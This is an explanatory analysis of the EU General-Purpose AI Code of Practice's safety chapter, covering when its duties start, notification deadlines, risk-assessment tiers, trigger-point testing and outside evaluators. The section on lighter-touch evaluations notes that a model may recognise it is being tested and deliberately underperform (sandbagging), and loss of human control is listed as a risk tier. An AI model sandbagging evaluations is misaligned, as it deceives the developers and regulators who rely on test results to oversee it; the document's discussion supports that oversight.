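# What the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI requires before a model is released

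## What is the code of practice, and whom does its safety chapter bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Independent experts wrote the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for every company that makes a general-purpose AI model, the kind of model that underlies chatbots and coding assistants. The third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the small number of companies behind the most advanced models.

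Much of the safety chapter concerns what a company does before it releases a model, including testing during training, deciding whether to continue, protecting against theft, and reporting to the regulator. A few legal terms, most of them from the Act rather than the code, determine how early in development these duties begin and whether they cover a model that never leaves the company.

### The AI Act's two tiers of duties

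The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly, without the need for national laws. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, wherever they are based.

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

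Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds a second tier of duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. This last duty covers more than release, extending to risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models (text reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter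 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*).

A risk is systemic if it is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale across the value chain (the companies that build on one another's work) and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

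Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on real numbers. A machine doing a billion billion of these every second would take about 116 days to reach that total. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold can still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of Article 52.

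The threshold may apply more widely than expected. Soder and Prović (2025) report in *From Code to Compliance* that the code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but about 33 models already met the threshold in July 2025. They call this a notable discrepancy, though the gap is probably smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models over the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act.

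The AI Office supervises these providers. It is legally a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and references to it in the Act count as references to the Commission. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, widened its remit. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both the model and the system.

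### What "placing on the market" means

Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the term "placing on the market", which Article 3(9) defines as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model to be distributed or used on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. The July 2026 amendments did not change either definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

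Under this definition, a free release counts as much as a paid one, but a launch confined to the United States is not covered. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so access for a few selected European businesses would seem to be enough, even if the public cannot yet use the model.

If a provider builds a model into its own AI system and then offers that system to others or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market, even if the provider never supplies it separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, bases this on recital 97 of the Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties on their own.

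The recital's exception for internal use applies only if the model serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, its use does not affect people's rights, and it is not a model with systemic risk. The last condition excludes the most advanced models from the exception. It is less clear whether that condition also brings them under the Act when nobody outside the company ever uses them.

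### Who wrote the code, and what signing does

The Act is deliberately broad. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not specify what counts as a sufficient assessment. European standards bodies would ordinarily fill in the detail, but Soder and Prović point out that this takes years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the AI Office organised the drafting of this one. Thirteen experts led the work over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed through written comments and workshops.

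Nine of the thirteen are named on the safety chapter. Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald; Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

A signatory can point to its adherence to the code when the AI Office asks how it meets Article 55. The Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

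The closing paragraphs of *Article 55* of the Act reserve the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for European harmonised standards, and only to the extent that a standard covers the duty in question. Some commentary, including CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the effect of signing the code by saying that it offers this presumption. In principle, a company could follow the whole chapter and still breach the Act. The Commission seems unlikely to pursue a company for faithfully doing what the Commission had declared adequate, but nothing in the code rules it out.

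The safety chapter binds only companies that have agreed to it, but every provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties under Article 55 of the Act. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and Soder and Prović expect such providers to face closer scrutiny.

### Who has signed, and who has not

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 by 9 September 2026. Eight companies, none of them a large AI developer, had left the list, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures.

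Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, the companies that matter most for the safety chapter, are still on the list of signatories. In October 2026 Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) again named all of these except Amazon as signatories. Many others on the list, such as the translation and writing-tool firms and the smaller national developers, may never train a model with systemic risk, and the safety chapter has no practical effect on them unless they do.

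xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the safety chapter and nothing else. It must therefore prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the code of "overreach". Meta refused the whole code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe "is heading down the wrong path on AI". The 2025 list had no Chinese companies, and none of the well-known Chinese developers appears on the September 2026 list.

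### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

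A model's release date therefore matters as well as its maker. In July 2025 CSET listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the 10^25 threshold. All of them were already out, so they fall under the 2027 deadline. A new model released by the same companies a month later did not get this extra time, although the Commission could not fine anyone over it for its first year.

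### The ten commitments

The safety chapter consists of ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" beneath it. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces them in full. In plain words, a signatory undertakes to:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how the company manages systemic risk across its models, and keep it current.
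2. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model and write scenarios for each.
3. Analyse each of those risks, using model evaluations and other evidence.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide by them whether to go on with development, release or use.
5. Put safety mitigations in place along the entire model lifecycle.
6. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
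7. Give the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market, and keep the report up to date.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company, with the resources to match and a healthy risk culture.
9. Track, document and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records of how it has carried out the chapter, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

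As summarised here, only the seventh commitment is timed to a model's release. The fourth covers decisions about development, release and use, while the fifth, sixth and ninth apply throughout the "entire model lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run under the Commission's guidelines.

### How to read the chapter

If Article 3 of the Act defines a term used in the chapter, that definition prevails. The chapter's glossary covers other terms. Signatories also agree to read the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The main example is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the code. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that these guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU's Court of Justice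 has the final say on what the Act means.

In recital (i) of the chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret every commitment and measure in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that the rapid pace of AI development makes this particularly important. If a measure can be read in two ways, the reading that does more to reduce systemic risk should usually win. Recital (c) tempers this somewhat by making the depth of scrutiny proportionate to the risk and sparing companies from repeating assessments that are still appropriate.

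Article 3 of the Act does not define "model lifecycle", so the guidelines and the rule of purpose help determine what it means. Article 3 does define "placing on the market", and a voluntary code cannot widen that definition, however good the safety reasons. A broad reading of the chapter may add to what signatories have promised, but it cannot impose Article 55 duties on a company that the Act leaves out.

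### Release and internal use

Article 55 will certainly apply to a model that a company plans to release in the EU. The dispute is over how much testing, protection and reporting is required before release, and when in training these duties begin.

The other concerns a model that stays inside the company, as a research prototype or as a tool for its own engineers. It is uncertain whether the Act applies to such a model at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on models before they are placed on the market, and *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Three provisions point the other way: the words "development" and "use" in Article 55, the systemic-risk condition in recital 97, and the chapter's first measure, which requires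 a signatory's Framework to take into account the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells. A company could have to spend months testing a model it plans to sell and, if IAPP's reading is right, have no obligations under the Act for a stronger one that it uses only internally.

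## When in a model's development do the duties begin?

A signatory that plans to release a model in the EU must meet at least two deadlines well before the release, one for notifying the Commission of the model and one for finishing its Framework. It is less clear whether the heavier duties of Article 55, on risk assessment, mitigation and security, also begin during training, because the Commission's reading of the Act and the Act's scope clause support different answers.

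### The model lifecycle

Article 55 does not say when in a model's development the duties begin. Its duty to assess risks mentions "development" only as a source of risk. Recital 114, however, says providers should continuously assess and reduce systemic risks, taking "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 says they should protect the model and its physical infrastructure over the same period, "if appropriate".

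In recital (a) of the chapter, signatories recognise that the lifecycle includes development "before and after a model has been placed on the market" (Samwald and colleagues). Under Measure 1.2, they undertake to keep assessing risk throughout the lifecycle, partly through lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points, and to adjust their mitigations to the results.

Section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the start of the duties at the large pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions or do particular jobs, comes later. A footnote describes the large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities, possibly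 after smaller experimental runs.

Those smaller runs therefore fall outside the lifecycle, and so does most of the work of collecting and cleaning data. This boundary is slightly awkward because the chapter's first example of a safety mitigation is filtering the training data, and a company that starts thinking about filtering only when the lifecycle begins has started too late.

The Commission does not expect full-scale testing from the first day. Risk assessment may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, all in proportion to the risk. The Commission's wording differs by duty. Providers must write technical documentation and a summary of training content for models "placed on the market", but they must assess and reduce systemic risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", with no mention of the market.

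### One model, many versions

When a model's lifecycle starts depends on what counts as one model. Developers usually keep changing a model after training it, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with others, and sell the results under new names. The Commission therefore treats everything that a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as development of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, says that the original provider's later work never creates a new model, however much computing power it takes. Only another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, normally by using more than a third of the original training compute.

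The European Commission explains on its AI Act Service Desk that it chose this rule for legal certainty, because nobody can yet say which changes are big enough to make a new model. It accepts that a product marketed as a new model may legally be an old one, and that outsiders may need unpublished training details to know whether it is.

The chapter's glossary also defines "model" broadly, covering versions the company does not release, including those with few safeguards. Several measures depend on this definition. For example, after release a signatory must give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Model Report must describe the versions the company uses as well as those it sells.

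This has a large effect on unreleased work. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in spring, then spends the summer training the same base model into a far more capable version that it doesn't release. In the Commission's view, the company is still developing a model that is already on the market, so it cannot call the summer's work pre-release research. The dispute about when the duties begin concerns only the period before the first version goes on the market. A new large pre-training run creates a new model, and that period starts again.

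The rule can also favour the provider. The Commission concedes that a "release" now may still benefit from the 2027 deadline for older models if it descends from one of them. The rule is less clear for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Commission names this among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a company trains from scratch on a larger one's outputs could plausibly count as a version of the larger model or as a separate model.

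### The exclusion for work before release

Article 2(8) counts against all this because it excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The only exception is testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines for AI systems but not for models.

Under Recital 25, the exclusion covers product-oriented research, testing and development as well as academic and exploratory research. The recital adds that a company must still comply with the Act if it places the result of that work on the market.

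Other provisions are consistent with the exclusion. The Article 3 definitions of a provider and of a general-purpose AI model both depend on placing on the market, as does the scope clause in Article 2(1)(a). The July 2026 amendments left that clause in place, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Recital 97 states that the obligations for providers of these models apply once the models are on the market.

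### Do the duties start with training or with release?

One reading, which can be called the training reading, takes the Commission's description of the lifecycle literally. The duties bind the company from the start of the large pre-training run, so a company that neglects them in the third month of training is in breach that month. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that lifecycle-wide obligations apply "from the start of its pre-training run". On the other reading, the release reading, the duties arise only on release, but the company can then meet them only with work it did earlier.

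The guidelines give good support to the reading that the duties begin during training. The European Commission holds that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the conditions for systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the duties then apply from the day the model met the conditions, no matter when the Commission found out. Neither rule mentions release. There is also a practical reason, since thieves can steal a model during training and a duty to protect it that began at release would come too late.

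But the guidelines do not give one consistent start date. The lifecycle begins with the pre-training run, while the systemic-risk duties begin when the model meets the conditions, normally when its training compute passes 10^25 operations. On the first day of a run, the model has used almost no compute and can do almost nothing. The two start dates can probably be reconciled if the duties attach when the model crosses the threshold and cover its whole lifecycle from then on, though a sensible company would prepare in advance. On this view, "from the start of pre-training" is legally a little early for the duties to begin.

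Article 2(8) is the harder problem for the training reading, because it is an operative provision that neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can override. The words "development" and "lifecycle" would still have a purpose if nothing before release counted, though supporters of the training reading could answer that they would not. The words would cover the development that providers continue after release, and would also determine what a company has to show on release day, such as an assessment of risks that arose in training. Recital 114 expects providers to carry out the necessary evaluations particularly before the first placing on the market, which is consistent with a duty that falls due at release and takes months to prepare for.

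Article 52(1) is a problem for the release reading because it obliges providers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which is usually before training. If Article 2(8) removed every duty before release, this part of Article 52(1) would have almost no effect. Defenders of the release reading would probably reply that a specific rule prevails over a general one, so the notification duty applies before release and Article 55 does not. That is reasonable, but it requires accepting that the lawmakers did not mean Article 2(8) to be absolute, which makes it easier to argue for other exceptions.

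The Service Desk answers can support either side. In them, the European Commission writes that the Act regulates general-purpose models "that are placed on the Union market, including their development and use". This covers development, but only of models that reach the market.

On the text of the Act alone, the release reading seems stronger for Article 55. A company planning an EU release would still be unwise to rely on it, because the Commission will enforce on the basis of its guidelines, the Court of Justice has not ruled, and a signatory has in any case promised to act throughout the model's lifecycle. The choice of reading also makes little difference to the work for a model released on schedule, since a company cannot go back after release to secure a finished training run or test an intermediate version it did not save.

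### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the 10^25 threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The guidelines explain when a company is taken to know that its model will cross the threshold. According to Recital 112, providers can tell before training ends, because training needs considerable planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. The European Commission concludes that they should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period starts. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected use of compute throughout the lifecycle, in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

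The Commission's guidelines require somewhat less certainty than the Act before a provider must notify. Article 52(1) uses the phrase "becomes known", whereas under the guidelines a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A company that expects to cross the threshold but has not finally decided the size of the training run would probably have to notify under the guidelines, but could argue that the Act does not require it.

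The total includes more than pre-training. According to the Service Desk answers, for example, it includes the compute a company uses to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A model pre-trained with 8×10^24 operations would be under the 10^25 threshold when that run ended, but a further 3×10^24 of later training would take it to 1.1×10^25. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of realising that the model would cross the threshold.

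The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached the estimate. A provider that disputes the systemic-risk classification makes its case in the notification, and can cite forecast benchmark results if the model does not exist yet. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk that still exists.

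A provider's duties still apply while it contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine under Article 101 as well as designation of its model.

It is not entirely clear whether a company must notify the European Commission of a model it does not plan to release in the EU. On its question-and-answer page about the guidelines, the Commission tells providers to notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", but further down it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The second wording fits the Act's scope better. For a model that a company plans to release in the EU, the notification date is the same under either wording.

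### When the Framework is due

The chapter ties its first deadline to this notification. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have confirmed its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. The release limit comes first only if the company notifies less than six weeks before release, which might happen if a model crosses the threshold late, in fine-tuning. For a large run planned from the start, the four-week limit will nearly always come first. Under Measure 1.4, the company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

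The four weeks run from the actual notification, so a company that notifies early has to finish its Framework early. This gives companies a small incentive to use the whole two weeks allowed for notification. Notifying later than that would breach Article 52(1).

This can leave a gap at the start of training. A signatory promises to run lighter-touch evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, at trigger points that its Framework describes. But if it notifies just before the training run begins, its first Framework is not due until several weeks into the run, so the trigger points may not be defined until then.

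The gap is smaller for established developers, because a Framework covers the whole company and carries over from one model to the next. The Framework must include estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. When the company reviews whether the Framework is adequate, it must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. A planned model can therefore affect the Framework before the model's lifecycle has begun.

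### A worked calendar

Suppose a company has signed the chapter, has never had a model with systemic risk, and has no Framework. It plans a pre-training run of 5×10^25 operations over 100 days, at a steady 5×10^23 a day, and intends to release the model in the EU on 4 October 2027. All the dates are invented.

| Date | What happens | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company reserves the chips and estimates the total at 5×10^25 | The two weeks for notification start, because the company knows that the model will pass 10^25 |
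| 25 January | The company notifies the Commission | Last day under Article 52(1); the four weeks for the Framework start |
| 22 February | The company confirms its Framework | Last day under Measure 1.1 |
| 1 March | The large pre-training run starts | The lifecycle begins under the guidelines; last day to give the AI Office the Framework |
| 21 March | Training compute passes 10^25, after 20 full days | The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities; on the training reading, the Article 55 duties apply by now at the latest |
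| 8 June | Pre-training ends and fine-tuning follows | None new, since this is still the same model |
| 20 September | Two weeks remain before release | Outer limit for the Framework, which the company met in February |
| 4 October | The company releases the model | The full assessment and Model Report must be complete; on the release reading, the Article 55 duties begin |

On either reading, the notification and the Framework are due before training starts, seven or eight months before release. The readings differ over the period from March to October, when the company does nearly all of the training and testing.

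The early dates depend on when the company knew the model would cross the threshold. If it had made its first estimate on 26 February, the last working day before the run, it could have notified as late as 12 March and confirmed the Framework as late as 9 April. By 9 April the model would have been over the threshold for 19 days. The company would find that timetable hard to defend for a run of this size, since it must have reserved the chips long before.

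### If the release slips or never comes

Suppose that in late September the company postpones the release to 7 February 2028 and keeps training the model over the winter. The notification and the Framework remain in place. On the training reading, every other duty continues, so the company must keep assessing the model, protecting it and tracking serious incidents for the extra four months. On the release reading, Article 55 requires nothing from the company until February. It will then need an up-to-date assessment, and the September assessment may no longer be good enough if the model has become more capable since.

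The difference would matter most if something went wrong before the release. If intruders copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in November, the Commission could, on the training reading, investigate whether the company had protected them adequately and fine it if not. On the release reading, the Act would not yet have applied to the model. The Commission could probably still ask about the theft after the release in February, as part of what the company knows about the model's risks, but it would have difficulty punishing the company for breaching a duty it did not yet have.

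The chapter is also weak on Framework reviews before release. A signatory must review its Framework every 12 months, but the 12 months start when the model is placed on the market, so no annual review is due while this company's first model awaits release. Until then, the company must review the Framework only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the document, or its own compliance with it, has become materially inadequate.

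If the company cancels the release, then under the release reading the Article 55 duties never arose. Under the training reading, the company would have been under those duties since March at the latest, but it would never have become the model's provider as the Act defines the term, because it never placed the model on the market. The Commission would have to argue that a company can breach a provider's duties without ever becoming a provider. It might try to rely on the company's intention to release the model, but Article 3 contains no such test. The chapter's security undertaking would still apply, because a signatory undertakes to keep its security measures in place until it has published the model's parameters or securely deleted them, with no exception for cancelled releases.

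Cancelling a product does not necessarily cancel the model. If the company drops the version it planned for October and a year later releases another version from the same pre-training run, then on the Commission's view it has released the same model. The assessments, security and incidents of 2027 would then belong to the lifecycle of a model on the market, even on the release reading. A company that shelves a model but keeps the weights would therefore do well to keep its records and protections too.

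## What risk assessment is required during training and internal testing?

Measure 1.2 of the chapter divides the continuous risk assessment that signatories have promised into two levels. During training and internal testing, the company runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance. Before release, and on certain other occasions, it must carry out a full assessment, which takes weeks and normally involves outside testers. The scrutiny a model receives before the company's own staff start using it therefore depends mostly on which trigger points the company chooses and how it responds to the results.

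### Trigger points

Samwald and colleagues give six examples of what can define a trigger point: time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute and affordances. A company might test its model every three months, each time the training compute doubles, at the end of a training stage, or before more people get access. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or browsing the internet. More of either can make a model more capable without further training.

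A company may use some or all of these, or others, as long as its choice is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company that tested a fast-improving model only once a year would therefore struggle to defend its choice.

The test may be automated, does not have to meet the quality rules in Appendix 3, and has no minimum length under Measure 1.2. Running a fixed set of benchmark questions overnight on a saved copy of the model would probably qualify, if the questions are relevant to the systemic risks.

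*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, illustrates a fairly complete set of trigger points for testing. In the November 2025 version, the developer tests the model each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles and after each stage of post-training. It also tests before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, before the model runs significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. METR doubts that the document is state of the art and does not offer it as a model of good practice. It also left a blank where the developer would have to justify its trigger points.

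A company that scheduled tests by compute alone would leave large gaps. In the earlier example, the 100-day training run reaches 10^24 operations after two days. If the company then tested each time compute doubled, it would test on days 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. It would run no tests in the last 36 days or during fine-tuning, which usually adds little compute but can add a lot of capability. Testing at each four-fold increase would leave only two tests, on days 8 and 32.

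### What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the trigger points, explain how the company uses them and justify the choice. The AI Office can see the planned tests and question them, but the chapter gives it no power to approve them in advance.

The Framework must also contain forecasts, which depend on "systemic risk tiers". A tier is a measurable level of risk that the company defines mainly by what a model can do, for example whether it can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Tiers are compulsory for four risks that the chapter specifies:

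- helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For every risk that has tiers, the company must forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes jointly with other providers. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Because the forecast concerns when the company will "have" such a model, it covers models still in training or internal testing as well as those ready for sale.

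Measure 1.1 does not link the forecasts to the trigger points, so a company could predict that it will pass a cyber tier in June and schedule no test between April and September. But it would have trouble calling that schedule appropriate, and an AI Office official who read both parts of the Framework would probably notice the mismatch.

### When a quick test must lead to more

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to act on what they learn from lighter-touch evaluations, post-release monitoring and serious incidents. They can test for more risks, test one risk more rigorously, or go straight to a full assessment.

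The measure contains no score or other threshold that makes any of this compulsory. The firmest obligation comes from the company's own Framework, because signatories promise to implement the processes they have written into it. If the Framework requires further testing after a score above 35% on a cyber test, the company has to do it. If the Framework is vague, a dispute would depend on what was "appropriate". The chapter's rule of interpretation favours the reading that does more to reduce risk, but the AI Office would find a breach much harder to prove.

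Under this arrangement, the decision to assess a model more thoroughly rests on the weakest evidence. Quick tests tend to underestimate a model's capabilities because testers put little effort into drawing them out. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques against both problems in a full assessment, but not at a trigger point. A low score from an automated test is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially late in training.

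The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most full-quality evaluations. Running five in sequence, one at each doubling in the run described above, would take at least 100 business days, which is longer than the run itself. Most of that effort would go into early versions of the model that nobody will use. A two-level system therefore seems reasonable, but it only works if companies set the score that triggers further testing well below the level that would worry them.

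### The full assessment

A full assessment has four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so careful work during training can save time before release.

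The signatory must do this at least before placing the model on the market. It must do it again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its published or reported reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, which is also when it must update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. The examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more inference compute
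- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or a near miss
- new evidence that earlier evaluations were misleading

A signatory must update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

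These conditions apply only if there is a Model Report, which a company does not have to produce until release. Before a model's first release, only two things can lead to a full assessment: the approaching release and the company's own response to a quick test. Once a first version is on the market, the Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model. If the company then trains a much stronger version for its own staff, its earlier reasons for calling the risks acceptable may well no longer hold. It would then have to do a new full assessment, even if it never releases the stronger version.

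A company must finish the assessment before it releases a changed model. The deadline is softer if it does not release the change, in which case it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. Staff could therefore be using the stronger version for some weeks before the assessment is complete.

### The two levels compared

| | Lighter-touch evaluation | Full assessment |
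|---|---|---|
| When | At trigger points in the signatory's Framework | Before release, when the Model Report needs updating, or when earlier results call for it |
| Quality rules | None of those in Appendix 3 | Results must be accurate, carry over to real conditions and be reproducible |
| Elicitation | No set standard | State of the art, matching at least the skill of likely misusers and the expected conditions of use |
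| Time | No minimum | 20 business days or more for most risks and methods, given as an example |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Required, with two exceptions |
| Reporting | Records that the AI Office can request | A Model Report by the time of release, or an updated one |

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra fine-tuning. In a full assessment, testers must do this at least as well as the people likely to misuse the model could. If the company plans to build the model into a coding agent, testers must also evaluate it with the tools the agent would have.

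Appendix 3 also has rules on the testers. They should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, which a company can show through a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work. They need enough computing power and staff, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal workings.

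The 20 business days cover designing or adapting the tests, running them and analysing the results. Samwald and colleagues give the figure as an example of what is appropriate for most risks, so a company could justify less time for an easy test and might need more for a harder one. Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate time, on the same terms.

Outside evaluators must be independent of the signatory in finance, operations and management. A signatory can do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The code suggests searching through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company with no evaluators lined up should therefore begin about eight weeks before release, to allow four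 weeks for the call and four for the testing.

Lighter-touch evaluations require less documentation, but a signatory must still keep a detailed description of every evaluation it conducts under the chapter and give it to the AI Office on request. If the result of a quick test helps to explain the model's risks, it also belongs in the eventual Model Report. That report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

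### Testing before internal use

The code does not require outside testing before a signatory starts using a new model internally, unless something has already triggered a full assessment. The duty to appoint outside evaluators is in Appendix 3, which governs the evaluations in a full assessment. Signatories also promise to give independent researchers access after release, but only to models on the market and versions of them with weaker safeguards. While a model is still internal, the signatory must run lighter-touch evaluations, but only at the trigger points it has set. If it has set none for wider staff access, it may not have to test the model at that point.

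When a company decides to use a model internally, it can probably rely on its latest judgement that the risks are acceptable, updated with the results of quick tests. A stricter reading is possible, because signatories may proceed with developing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and they must base that judgement on the identification and analysis of risks, the first two steps of a full assessment. This could mean that every decision to use a model internally needs something close to a full assessment first. But the same rule covers development, so a company would also need one to continue training, and lighter-touch evaluations would then have almost no purpose. Internal use is also not on Measure 1.2's list of when a full assessment is due.

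### How the drafts dealt with timing

The drafters had considered a firmer rule. The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups, including Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and Matthias Samwald, circulated three drafts before the final text: *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

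| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Framework updated, evaluators ready | Framework prepared, risks assessed, evaluators ready | Framework in place and assessment begun, at the latest four weeks after notification | Framework confirmed, at the latest four weeks after notification |
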